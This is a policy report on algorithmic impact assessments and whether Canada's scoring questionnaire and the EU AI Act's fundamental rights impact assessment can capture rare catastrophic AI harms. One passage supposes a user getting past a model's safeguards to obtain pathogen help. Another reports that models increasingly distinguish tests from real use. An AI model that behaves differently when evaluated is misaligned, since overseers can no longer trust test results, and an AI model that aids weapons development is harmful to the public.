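# Algorithmic impact assessments and low-probability catastrophic AI risks

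## What are impact assessments and catastrophic AI risks?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of an automated system's likely effects, which an organisation normally carries out before using the system. For example, a government department that wants software to help decide who receives a benefit first describes what the software will do, works out whom it could harm and how badly, and commits to safeguards. Canada requires its federal departments to do this with a standard questionnaire. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), a similar review of the system's effects on people's legal rights.

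The people who designed algorithmic impact assessments were mostly concerned with discrimination, wrongful decisions and loss of privacy. AI companies have since built models that write working code and answer expert-level science questions, which has raised the concern that such a model might help someone kill thousands of people. By most accounts, a harm of that kind is unlikely in any given year, but it would be far larger than anything the early assessments dealt with. Whether an impact assessment can address this risk depends a good deal on its original purpose.

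### Where impact assessment came from

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969, and it became law on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to use an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. At a Senate hearing in April 1969, witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, had urged senators to add an "action-forcing" mechanism, and the environmental impact statement was the result. When a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement covering the expected impact, unavoidable adverse effects, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The agency must consult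 other agencies and make the statement public.

NEPA requires agencies to assess environmental effects, but not to choose the greener option. An agency may report that a road will destroy a wetland and still build the road. Opponents sue over missing or inadequate impact statements, and courts often stop the project until the agency corrects the problem. The same part of the law, *42 U.S. Code § 4332* (2015), also requires agencies to develop methods for considering "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" alongside economic and technical factors when making decisions. So Congress did not intend to limit the first impact assessments to effects that could already be quantified.

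Privacy impact assessments came next. Governments and companies began making them in the mid-1990s, and the EU's data protection regulation later required a version from organisations whose handling of personal data puts people at high risk. Human rights impact assessments developed separately, supported by the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights. Companies have mostly used them after something went wrong, as Nike did after allegations of child labour in its supply chain. Companies also decide for themselves what to do about the findings. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the EU assessment to both kinds. The FRIA covers a broad range of rights, as human rights assessments do, and must be done before harm occurs, as data protection assessments must.

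Algorithmic impact assessments took shape in 2018. In February, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, proposed them in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) to a task force on automated decisions that New York City was about to set up. In April, its researchers published the full proposal, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). They worried that public agencies were using software to score defendants, direct police patrols, evaluate teachers or match children to schools while the public knew almost nothing about it. In New Orleans, for example, the city council had little occasion to notice the police's predictive system because the data company Palantir had supplied it free of charge.

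Under their scheme an agency would publish its own definition of an "automated decision system" and disclose each system before acquiring it. It would assess the system's effects on fairness, justice and bias, and plan how outside researchers could examine it in use. The public could then comment, and go to an oversight body or a court if the agency's work was poor. The agency would repeat the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

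Reisman and colleagues recognized that the definition would be hard to get right, since a broad one would include spell-checkers and a narrow one would leave out school placement systems. Their sample wording for an education agency covers tools "used to measure or evaluate an individual teacher's performance". The unit of assessment is therefore a particular tool used for a particular job in a particular office. That was a sensible unit in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

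Others quickly adopted the idea, though not always with the same aims. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* lists Canada's checklist for its agencies, human rights assessments that Facebook and Google commissioned, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress that would have required companies with many users to carry out impact assessments. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but the European Parliament got one added during negotiations.

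### The common steps

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from a research institute that studies technology's social effects, compared five older kinds of impact assessment and found the same components in all of them. In one of its examples, from 2014, the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Using federal land triggered a compulsory assessment. Anadarko hired consultants, who described the project and the site, including its air, soil, water, vulnerable species and historic remains. They identified what the wells would affect, graded each impact by severity, and recommended mitigation where they could. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with not drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to decide whether to allow the project, published the assessment, accepted comments from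 anyone, and issued the permit.

An AIA follows much the same steps as an environmental assessment but examines effects on people rather than on soil and water. It usually begins when an agency decides to automate a task. The organisation describes the system and its data, identifies the people it will affect, rates the possible harm, and records how it will mitigate that harm. It then publishes some or all of the result and reviews it on a fixed date or when the system changes. Regimes differ most in which systems they cover and who judges the result. Some exempt whole classes of system, and Data & Society expects organisations to exploit these exemptions. Many let the organisation judge its own assessment. In the Wyoming case, an outside agency could have refused the permit, whereas a company that commissions its own human rights assessment answers only to the public.

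The rating step matters most for rare harms because it makes harms comparable. In 2016 the city of Menlo Park, California, ordered a fiscal impact assessment of a proposed development, and the consultants measured its effects on schools, street safety and jobs only by their impact on the city's budget. This made the decision manageable but gave no weight to effects without a budget line.

Data & Society distinguishes an impact from a harm. In a hiring tool, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a woman unfairly loses the job. On this account, an impact is a measurable stand-in that somebody has chosen, and it exists only where some party is answerable for it. The institute was writing about communities and individuals, not catastrophes, but the argument applies to both. An assessment is likely to leave out a harm that nobody has a measure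 for and that no single party must answer for.

### Providers, deployers and general-purpose models

Both providers and deployers can fill in that form. A provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. A software company that sells a claims-handling program is a provider, and the benefits office that runs it is a deployer. An office that writes its own program is both. The AI Act gives the two roles different assessment duties. As Mantelero explains, the FRIA in Article 27 applies only to deployers, while providers of high-risk systems must consider fundamental rights as part of the risk management that Article 9 requires.

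The arrangement assumes that each system has a purpose, but a general-purpose model does not have one in the same way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Other companies add an interface, data and instructions to such a model and sell the result as a legal assistant or a claims handler. The model's provider is then a third organisation in the chain. The benefits office knows its claimants, the software company knows the program, and the provider knows, as far as anyone does, what the underlying model can do.

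### Risk, tail risk and catastrophic risk

Regulators use "risk" to mean a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Mantelero notes that EU digital law treats "risk assessment" and "impact assessment" as one idea, and he uses the terms interchangeably.

Suppose one harm has a 50% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 million, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each year and would cost $1 trillion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Over a decade, an inspector would expect to see the first harm about five times, but would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of seeing the second.

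A tail risk is an unlikely but extremely severe outcome, such as a trillion-dollar harm. A catastrophic risk is defined only by the size of the possible harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, though some laws set a lower threshold. The two usually go together, but a disaster with a one in three chance of happening each year would be catastrophic without being a tail risk. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) borrows the term "black swans" for catastrophic tail events and cites COVID-19 to show the damage that overlooking them can cause.

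The one-in-a-million figure was made up, and there may be no way to get a real one. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than risks in the regulator's sense, because nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. In Fry's example of ordinary risk regulation, by contrast, European meat inspectors know that they are protecting public health, and they know which bacteria to look for in a carcass.

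### One refused benefit, one mass-casualty attack

Suppose a disability benefits office buys software that reads applications and recommends decisions. The software misreads a medical form, a busy official accepts the recommendation, and a man who qualifies gets nothing. Now suppose someone with a grudge and no training in biology asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen, gets past its safeguards, and causes an outbreak that kills thousands.

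Both cases are illustrations, but each has some basis in evidence. Data & Society cites documented harms close to the first, including false arrests after bad facial recognition matches. The evidence for the second is thinner and of a different kind. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help. The researchers also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable than before.

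The office has a record of the man who lost his benefit. It can ask people like him about their concerns before it starts using the software, and he can appeal afterwards. The victims of the outbreak have no such connection to the system. They may live in another country and never have used an AI model. Because everyone could be affected, there is no sensible way to choose "affected communities" to consult.

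The cases differ even more in frequency. An office that handles 40,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses one in a hundred makes 400 mistakes a year. An auditor can draw a sample, calculate an error rate, and check whether it is higher for some groups. But nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack that depended on a general-purpose model's help, so there is no error rate to calculate. Going two or three years without such an attack is also weak evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in fifty years.

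The two harms also have different causes. The wrongful refusal came from a misread form and a hurried official. The deployer can address both by testing the software on its own forms or by having a person check every refusal. The outbreak came from a user's intentions and the model's capabilities, which its provider determined through training and the choice of safeguards. There may be no deployer, only a user with an account. The model may not have malfunctioned either. Data & Society points out that algorithmic systems do harm when they work exactly as specified as well as when they fail. A model that competently answers a question from someone who intends to kill people is an extreme example.

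Present harms, the ones AI systems already cause, sometimes begin with the provider too, because a biased model can distort decisions in every office that uses it. And a deployer that puts an unreliable system in control of a power grid could cause a disaster without anyone intending harm.

### Oversight or design?

Impact assessments may miss tail risks only because their questionnaires were written with welfare and policing in mind and nobody added questions about such risks. Environmental assessment gives this explanation some support, because it was extended to a new kind of harm. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) does not specifically mention greenhouse gases. But ACUS records that in January 2023 the White House council overseeing NEPA advised agencies to consider their projects' effects on the climate, which are diffuse, slow and mostly felt far from the site.

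Perhaps the design of impact assessments instead excludes catastrophic risks. If a single use triggers the assessment, the deployer completes it, and the rating depends on how often a harm occurs, then nearly everyone who answered honestly would mark a question about mass casualties "not applicable". A new question would address an omission, but a fault in the design needs a different assessor or instrument.

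Writers disagree about how regulation should handle catastrophic AI risks. Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that proposals such as the AI Act, then still a draft, mainly target immediate risks, and that regulation should prepare for catastrophic ones as well as protect fairness and privacy. Mantelero thinks the rights-based method can be applied well beyond the cases in Article 27. He reads the Act as already requiring attention to fundamental rights from providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", its term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Fry doubts that sorting systems by calculated risk can work when nobody can calculate the risk. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that AI law is turning into risk regulation, which has many more tools than the impact assessment. Some would assess present harms and catastrophic risks separately,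 much as Bengio and colleagues leave bias and privacy to other bodies and concentrate on risks at the frontier. Other critics want catastrophic risk left out of impact assessments altogether, because considering it takes agency time away from people affected by existing errors, such as a man whose medical form was misread.

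## How does Canada score an automated system?

Canada's AIA is a good test of whether impact assessments leave out rare disasters deliberately or by mistake, because the government publishes the questions, the maximum points and the completed forms. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete the AIA. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and required new systems to comply from April 2020. The Secretariat's chronology, *Progress on AI in government*, lists amendments in 2021, in 2023 and, after a fourth review, on 24 June 2025.

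A department answers the questions about its own system. Answers that indicate risk add points, and the total places the project in one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

### Which systems need an assessment

The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version dated the same day as the 2025 amendment, sets five conditions, and a system needs an assessment only if it meets all of them:

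- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision, which is a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production, meaning that its results affect real clients.

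"Clients" are the people and businesses a department makes decisions about, including its own employees and people outside Canada.

Within those limits, the directive covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and it applies even when an official makes the final decision. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, and a program that summarises a client's file so that an officer can judge eligibility. It does not cover a chatbot that points the public to government websites, or the use of generative AI to summarise a news article or draft a document. An office could therefore use a general-purpose model without an assessment until an officer has it summarise a claimant's file for an eligibility decision.

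The directive does not cover test environments or systems that departments use only for research. The Secretariat says it does not want to burden researchers or discourage them from exploring what the technology can do. National security systems are also outside the directive, though the Secretariat urges departments that use them in administrative decisions to follow as much of it as they safely can.

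Changing the questions in Canada's AIA would not make it apply to the earlier outbreak example. The company that released the model is not a federal department, the person who asks the model for help with a pathogen is not a client, and no official is deciding anything about him.

The assessment can apply to some rare and deadly harms, however. The Secretariat's examples of administrative decisions include authorising a drug for sale. Transport Canada has assessed a program that estimates which air shipments bound for Canada might contain explosives, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), an article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. If that program rated a bomb as low-risk, everyone on an aircraft could die. The assessment covers this danger because it results from a department's decision.

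### From answers to points

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026, groups the 65 risk questions into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
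|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how far the system takes over from an official. The data questions cover personal information, security classification and where the data came from. The data questions carry slightly more points than the impact questions, 55 against 52. Kaye, who interviewed two of the officials in charge, reports that they set the points for each question by its importance relative to the others, and that using personal data raises a project's score. This weighting makes sense for a form shaped by privacy and administrative law, but it also means that a project can collect a third of the available points for its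 data even if it harms no one.

If a department gave the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions and scored nothing elsewhere, its system would get 31% of the maximum, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real system would score some points elsewhere, but it would need 76 of the remaining 117 to reach Level IV. A system that used harmless data could not reach Level IV, which starts at about 128 points, because the five areas other than data add up to only 114.

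The department then answers 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points. Four of them, worth 10 points in total, are about consultation, and the other 37 are about data quality, fair procedure and privacy. The department deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more.

A project with a raw impact score of 90 has 53% of the maximum and belongs in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which puts the project in Level II. The department could earn those 62 points without consulting anyone, since the mitigation questions that don't involve consultation offer 67.

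The deduction applies to the whole score, regardless of which risks produced it. Departments earn mitigation points for keeping an audit trail, removing names from data or giving clients a way to appeal. These measures help someone whose application the system got wrong. They would not help prevent a mass-casualty attack, but they would still reduce any points added for that risk.

### When the department does not know

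The Secretariat says officials who do not know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option", but gives no reason. The rule is cautious on the mitigation questions, because a department that cannot confirm it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. It has the opposite effect on the risk questions, because a team that has never looked into a possible harm gets a lower risk score than a team that looked and found one.

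This matters most when a department buys its technology. Officials may be unable to tell whether a vendor's algorithm will be difficult to explain. Under the rule they would answer "No", which scored zero points in the published assessments described below. If they had no idea how large a possible effect on health might be, they would also have to rate it as "little to no impact".

A few questions avoid the problem by letting officials answer "unsure". The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which sets out the form's new wording from spring 2025, includes this option for questions about whether training data represents the department's clients or contains biases that could lead to discrimination. Officials who choose it must explain why they are unsure. The questions about effects on health, rights and income have no such option. For a rare harm,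 officials often won't know the answer, and the rule then assigns the lowest score.

### What each level requires

The score is divided by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the level. The table combines the current bands with the requirements in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft of the revision that took effect in June 2025. The point ranges assume rounding to the nearest whole percent.

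| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official description | Little to no impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
| Share of maximum | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Points out of 169 | 0–43 | 44–85 | 86–127 | 128–169 |
| Outside expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human must decide | Human must decide |
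| Explanation to clients | General, published | Also individual, after a refusal | Also individual, after a refusal | Also individual, after a refusal |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Section numbers on the current tool page show that the Secretariat added at least two quality assurance clauses to the final text after the draft, but the main thresholds look stable. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, already required outside review at Level II and above and a human decision at Level III and above. That version did not require anyone to formally approve systems at Levels I and II. The draft required approval from the assistant deputy minister, the senior official who runs the programme.

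Up to Level III, the department that wants the system also scores and approves it. At Level IV, the decision goes to ministers outside the department. From Level II upwards, expert reviewers provide some independence, and they can come from universities, advocacy groups or contractors. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible.

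Nearly all these safeguards protect the person the department is deciding about. An official who makes the final decision can notice that the software misread a medical form, but can't see how someone elsewhere is using the same model.

### Two completed assessments

The two assessments below used version 0.10.0 of the form. In 2024, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page gave the maximum scores as 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation.

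Officers who handle Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, have to recalculate a claimant's payment when new information arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations a year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The model sorts old claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the claims in the "no change" group and assigns officers to the rest. Officers also check a random sample of closed claims, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

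Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) assessed two closely related tools for work permits. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which the website Moving2Canada reposted, the tools sort applications by complexity and confirm that applicants in routine cases are eligible. The tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes every final decision. IRCC staff wrote the rules without machine learning.

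| Risk area | Benefit recalculation | Work permits | Maximum at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 22 | 44 |
| Raw impact score | 30 | 52 | 126 |
| Share of maximum | 24% | 41% | |
| Impact level | I | II | |

Neither project earned enough mitigation points for the deduction. The benefits department's project had 29, and IRCC's had 35 when it needed 37. IRCC's project would have been Level II even with the deduction.

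The hand-written rules scored much higher than the machine-learning model because of the questions used to score them. IRCC got four points because its tools involve judgment, four more because a different part of the department had built them, and another three for working in an area of intense public scrutiny. Both departments chose "little to no impact" for all five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment. Each answer was worth one point, so severity contributed five points to each score. The remaining points came largely from how the departments had built the systems and what data they used.

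The benefits department's answer about claimants' economic interests shows how officials think about severity when they fill in the form. They reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and they described the "worst-case scenario" as the model putting a claim in the "no change" group although the claimant is owed more money. That scenario is one ordinary mistake about one person. It would be worse if the model made the same mistake about every claimant with a certain kind of work history, because the department could close thousands of underpaid claims before a spot check revealed the pattern. The department did not estimate how many people might lose money, and no question on the form required it to.

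The benefits department's Level I rating was also a close call. IRCC answered yes to the question "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" and got four points, while the benefits department answered no and got none. If it had answered yes, its score would have been 34 points, or 27%, which would have put it in Level II and required an outside expert to review the model. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the stakes are very high when deciding the size of an unemployed person's benefit.

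### What changed in 2025

The benefits department and IRCC both had to rate the impacts that their decisions "will have" on people's health and well-being, by choosing an answer to follow the words "will likely be". In the Secretariat's new form, officials rate the impacts that the decision "could have", and the answer follows "may be". The questions about rights, dignity, income and the environment changed in the same way, and "How long will impacts from the decision last?" became "How long could impacts from the decision last?"

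The change in wording could matter a great deal for rare harms. Suppose a tool that helps approve drugs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a lethal one through. Its impact on health "will likely be" small, so under the old wording an official could honestly leave out the lethal case. The new wording includes that case because it covers effects the decision could have.

It is hard to know how much weight officials will give this. The form gives no guidance on how unlikely a harm must be before they can ignore it. Some of its multiple-choice answers still describe probable outcomes, such as "Impacts are most likely to be brief". So do the definitions of the four levels in the Secretariat's 2024 draft, where a Level IV decision is one that "will likely have" very high impacts. The Secretariat's summary of the revision mentions more detailed questions and more space for explanations, but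 not rare or extreme harms, so the new verbs may reflect only drafting style.

The revision also removed a useful question about very high stakes, which had added four points to IRCC's score. The closest replacement is a new question about the effect on people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, with answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

The technology now counts for more of the score. Under the old form, questions about the system were worth no points, and questions about the algorithm were worth six out of 126. Together they are now worth 32 out of 169, or about 19%.

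### Misuse, and the model behind the system

In question 3.5 on the new form, officials must say whether the system could be "at heightened risk of being an exploitation target for malicious actors". The form's example is fraud for financial gain. Officials can answer only yes or no, with no space to describe the threat. The question concerns people who attack or cheat the department's system, such as a fraudster who learns which answers get a claim approved. One could stretch it to cover someone who hijacks a department's chatbot for another purpose, but it does not cover someone who misuses the same underlying model through an ordinary account. Under the directive, departments must assess security risks separately, but that duty also concerns the department's own system.

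Question 5.10 comes closer to addressing harm that starts with the model. It covers the environmental effects of the system's "development, operation, and maintenance", apart from any decision the department makes with it. Someone with no connection to the department could suffer those effects, and the harm could happen before the department bought the system. So the form already covers harms to outsiders that begin with development, but only environmental ones. However, a department that licenses a commercial model may not know how much electricity its training used, in which case the rule on unknown answers leads to "little to no impact".

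In the section on the algorithm, officials state whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is difficult to explain, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data, and whether it keeps learning in use. They also state whether it takes account of protected characteristics such as race, or could do so indirectly. They must then describe the model and explain why they chose it. They also classify the model as "discriminative" or "generative". The form gives linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes as examples of generative models. Both are statistical methods for sorting things into categories, and they are far older than the chatbots most officials would now associate with the word "generative".

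None of these questions is about what the model can do beyond the department's task. Officials do not have to find out whether anyone has tested the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, what the results were, or what safeguards its provider added. The form's questions about testing concern bias, fairness and performance for different groups of clients. An official could put the provider's safety results in the box for describing the model, but such descriptions earned no points in the two published assessments, so they would probably not affect the level.

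In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada called for scenario planning and compulsory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compared the safeguards it wanted to those in nuclear power and aviation. The spring 2025 form has no questions about scenario planning or safety cases.

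## What must be assessed under Article 27 of the EU AI Act?

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act lists six elements that an organisation must cover in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it starts using certain high-risk AI systems. It has no points or impact levels, unlike Canada's questionnaire, which scores a department's answers to determine its safeguards. No organisation has had to complete a FRIA yet, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation that amends the Act, postponed the duty until December 2027.

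### Who must assess, and which systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk for one of two reasons. Either the system belongs to a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device, or its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only Annex III systems need a FRIA, and only from some deployers:

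- A public body, or a private organisation that provides a public service such as healthcare or social housing, must assess every Annex III system it uses, except those for critical infrastructure.
- Any other deployer needs a FRIA only if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Fraud detection does not count as credit scoring.

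A city council that uses a high-risk program to screen job applicants will need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket chain that uses the same program will not. The European Parliament had wanted all deployers of Annex III systems to carry out the assessment, except for critical infrastructure systems, which the final Act also exempts. Mantelero reports that the other EU institutions pressed for the narrower version.

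The exception for critical infrastructure matters most for rare disasters. *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the exception covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These are the Annex III uses in which a single failure could most obviously hurt thousands of people at once. A state-owned electricity company can use AI to control a safety function on the grid without writing a FRIA. The system is still high-risk, so its provider must manage the risks, but Article 27 does not require the company to consider them.

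A system can also leave the high-risk category. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirm that a provider may judge its Annex III system to pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that judgment before selling the system and must register it. Nobody who uses the system then needs a FRIA.

### The six elements

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer's assessment must contain:

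- (a) a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with the purpose its provider intended;
- (b) the period over which the deployer intends to use it, and how often;
- (c) which kinds of people and groups the deployer's use of the system is likely to affect "in the specific context";
- (d) the particular harms that those people are likely to suffer, given what the provider has told the deployer;
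- (e) a description of how people will oversee the system, according to the provider's instructions;
- (f) the measures the deployer will take if those risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

Element (d) concerns only the people named under (c), and element (f) concerns only the risks named under (d). If the deployer leaves a group out of (c), the rest of the assessment therefore omits it too.

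A FRIA can cover deaths, since fundamental rights include the right to life. Article 27 also opens with broad wording, requiring deployers to assess the impact that use of the system "may produce". But points (c) and (d) both use the word "likely", which a deployer could read as permission to ignore improbable harms. Canada removed similar wording from its questions about impact in 2025. Mantelero takes "likely" as evidence that the assessment must predict harm, and he wants deployers to estimate likelihood as a matter of degree. On that reading, an improbable harm belongs in the assessment, with a low estimate of its likelihood.

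Element (f) is also ambiguous. On a plain reading, the deployer must say what it will do once something has gone wrong, and a complaints desk might be enough. Mantelero argues that a risk materialises earlier, when the deployer designs a use that could hurt someone. He compares this to the atomic bomb, where the risk became real during the tests and the harm came when an air force dropped it. If he is right, (f) requires prevention. His reading fits the purpose of an assessment made in advance, but the final text gives it little support because the legislators dropped Parliament's explicit requirement for a detailed mitigation plan.

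### What happens to the finished assessment

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must update the information when it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on the market, and submits a completed template. It may be excused from notifying if the authority has allowed early use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval, whereas a Canadian department needs the Treasury Board's consent for a Level IV system. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain the documents through the authority.

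The sanctions for skipping a FRIA are uncertain. The Act sets no specific fine, as Mantelero points out, and leaves the matter to member states, which can also decide how far to fine public bodies. The 2026 amendments added fines for other failures, but still set none for most deployers that skip a FRIA.

Many deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment of the same system. The original Article 27 provided that the FRIA would "complement" that assessment. Since July 2026, deployers may cite its relevant sections in the FRIA or copy them in. This saves work, but Mantelero found that data protection assessments usually give little attention to other rights, so a FRIA that relies on one may neglect those rights too.

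### When the duty starts

High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers explain in the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and moved Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter to two later dates:

| High-risk systems | New date | Do they need a FRIA? |
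|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from the deployers described above |
| Parts of regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | No |

Commercial guides have disagreed about whether Article 27's application date was also postponed. Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, which predates the final regulation, gives 2 August 2026 and says the date is unaffected. Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template* gives December 2027. The official text supports the later date. Article 27 is the last article of Section 3, so it is postponed with the rest of the section, and because it covers only Annex III systems, its new date is 2 December 2027.

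A public authority whose system was on the market before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private deployer of a system that old, such as a bank with a credit-scoring program, has to comply only if the program's design changes significantly. The recitals apply this allowance to a whole type and model of system, so a copy sold in 2029 can qualify if the provider sold the first one before December 2027.

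The template was probably unfinished in mid-2026, and it is uncertain whether it has been released since. The amended article provides that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, "shall develop" a questionnaire, but that wording would stay in the law even after the template was published. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a software vendor's guide from before the amendments, criticized the Office for not having published it, and Aona's later guide describes it as still in development.

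### What the provider must do

Article 9 places a separate duty on providers of all high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and remove or reduce them through design. How far "reasonably foreseeable" extends is contested. For risks that remain, providers must supply controls, information and training for deployers.

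The provider's duty under Article 9 is wider than the FRIA in one respect, since it covers health and safety directly, but it extends only to risks that the provider can reasonably address through design or technical information. Mantelero objects that this treats the product as if it worked in isolation. In his example, an AI system for health screening works correctly but gives more false alarms and misses more cases because the clinic feeds it results from poor diagnostic instruments, a problem that only someone who knows the clinic would foresee.

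The two assessments also differ on remaining risk. Under Article 9, a provider may accept some remaining risk in return for the system's benefits, as regulators allow in the chemical industry. Article 27 does not mention acceptable risk. Mantelero concludes that a deployer may accept a high risk to a fundamental right only if a competing right or interest justifies it.

When a high-risk system runs on a general-purpose model, information has to travel in two steps:

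1. The model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system make a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The European Union's 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. A supplier of free, open-source tools is exempt, but a supplier of a general-purpose model is not.
2. The system's provider gives the deployer instructions for use. These must cover known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

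The deployer uses those instructions for elements (d) and (e). It has no explicit right to the provider's full risk assessment, an omission that Mantelero criticises. The 2026 amendments strengthened only the link between the model's supplier and the system's provider, so the benefits office learns about the model through the system's provider.

### Mantelero's method

Article 27 lists the topics a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must cover but gives no method for rating a risk. Mantelero proposes a three-stage method, to be repeated whenever the technology or its setting changes.

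In the first stage, experts describe the system, its setting and the people it could affect, and ask whether the deployer needs AI. Mantelero credits Canada's form for including a question about alternatives, and he would ask this again at the end, when the risks are clearer.

The second stage rates each right separately. The experts judge four things on a scale of low, medium, high and very high, and combine them in pairs on four-by-four grids:

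- Probability, meaning how likely the bad outcome is, and exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk it could reach, together give the likelihood.
- Gravity, meaning how badly the outcome would damage the right, and effort, meaning how hard it would be to reverse, together give the severity.

A final grid combines likelihood and severity into one rating for that right. Such grids have known weaknesses with very rare events. Mantelero does not add the ratings for different rights together, which is a common fault, because strong data protection cannot make up for discrimination. His main complaint about Canada's form is that it adds scores in this way, and rights could contribute at most 20 of the 126 points available when he wrote. He also found no evidence for the form's 80% threshold and 15% deduction.

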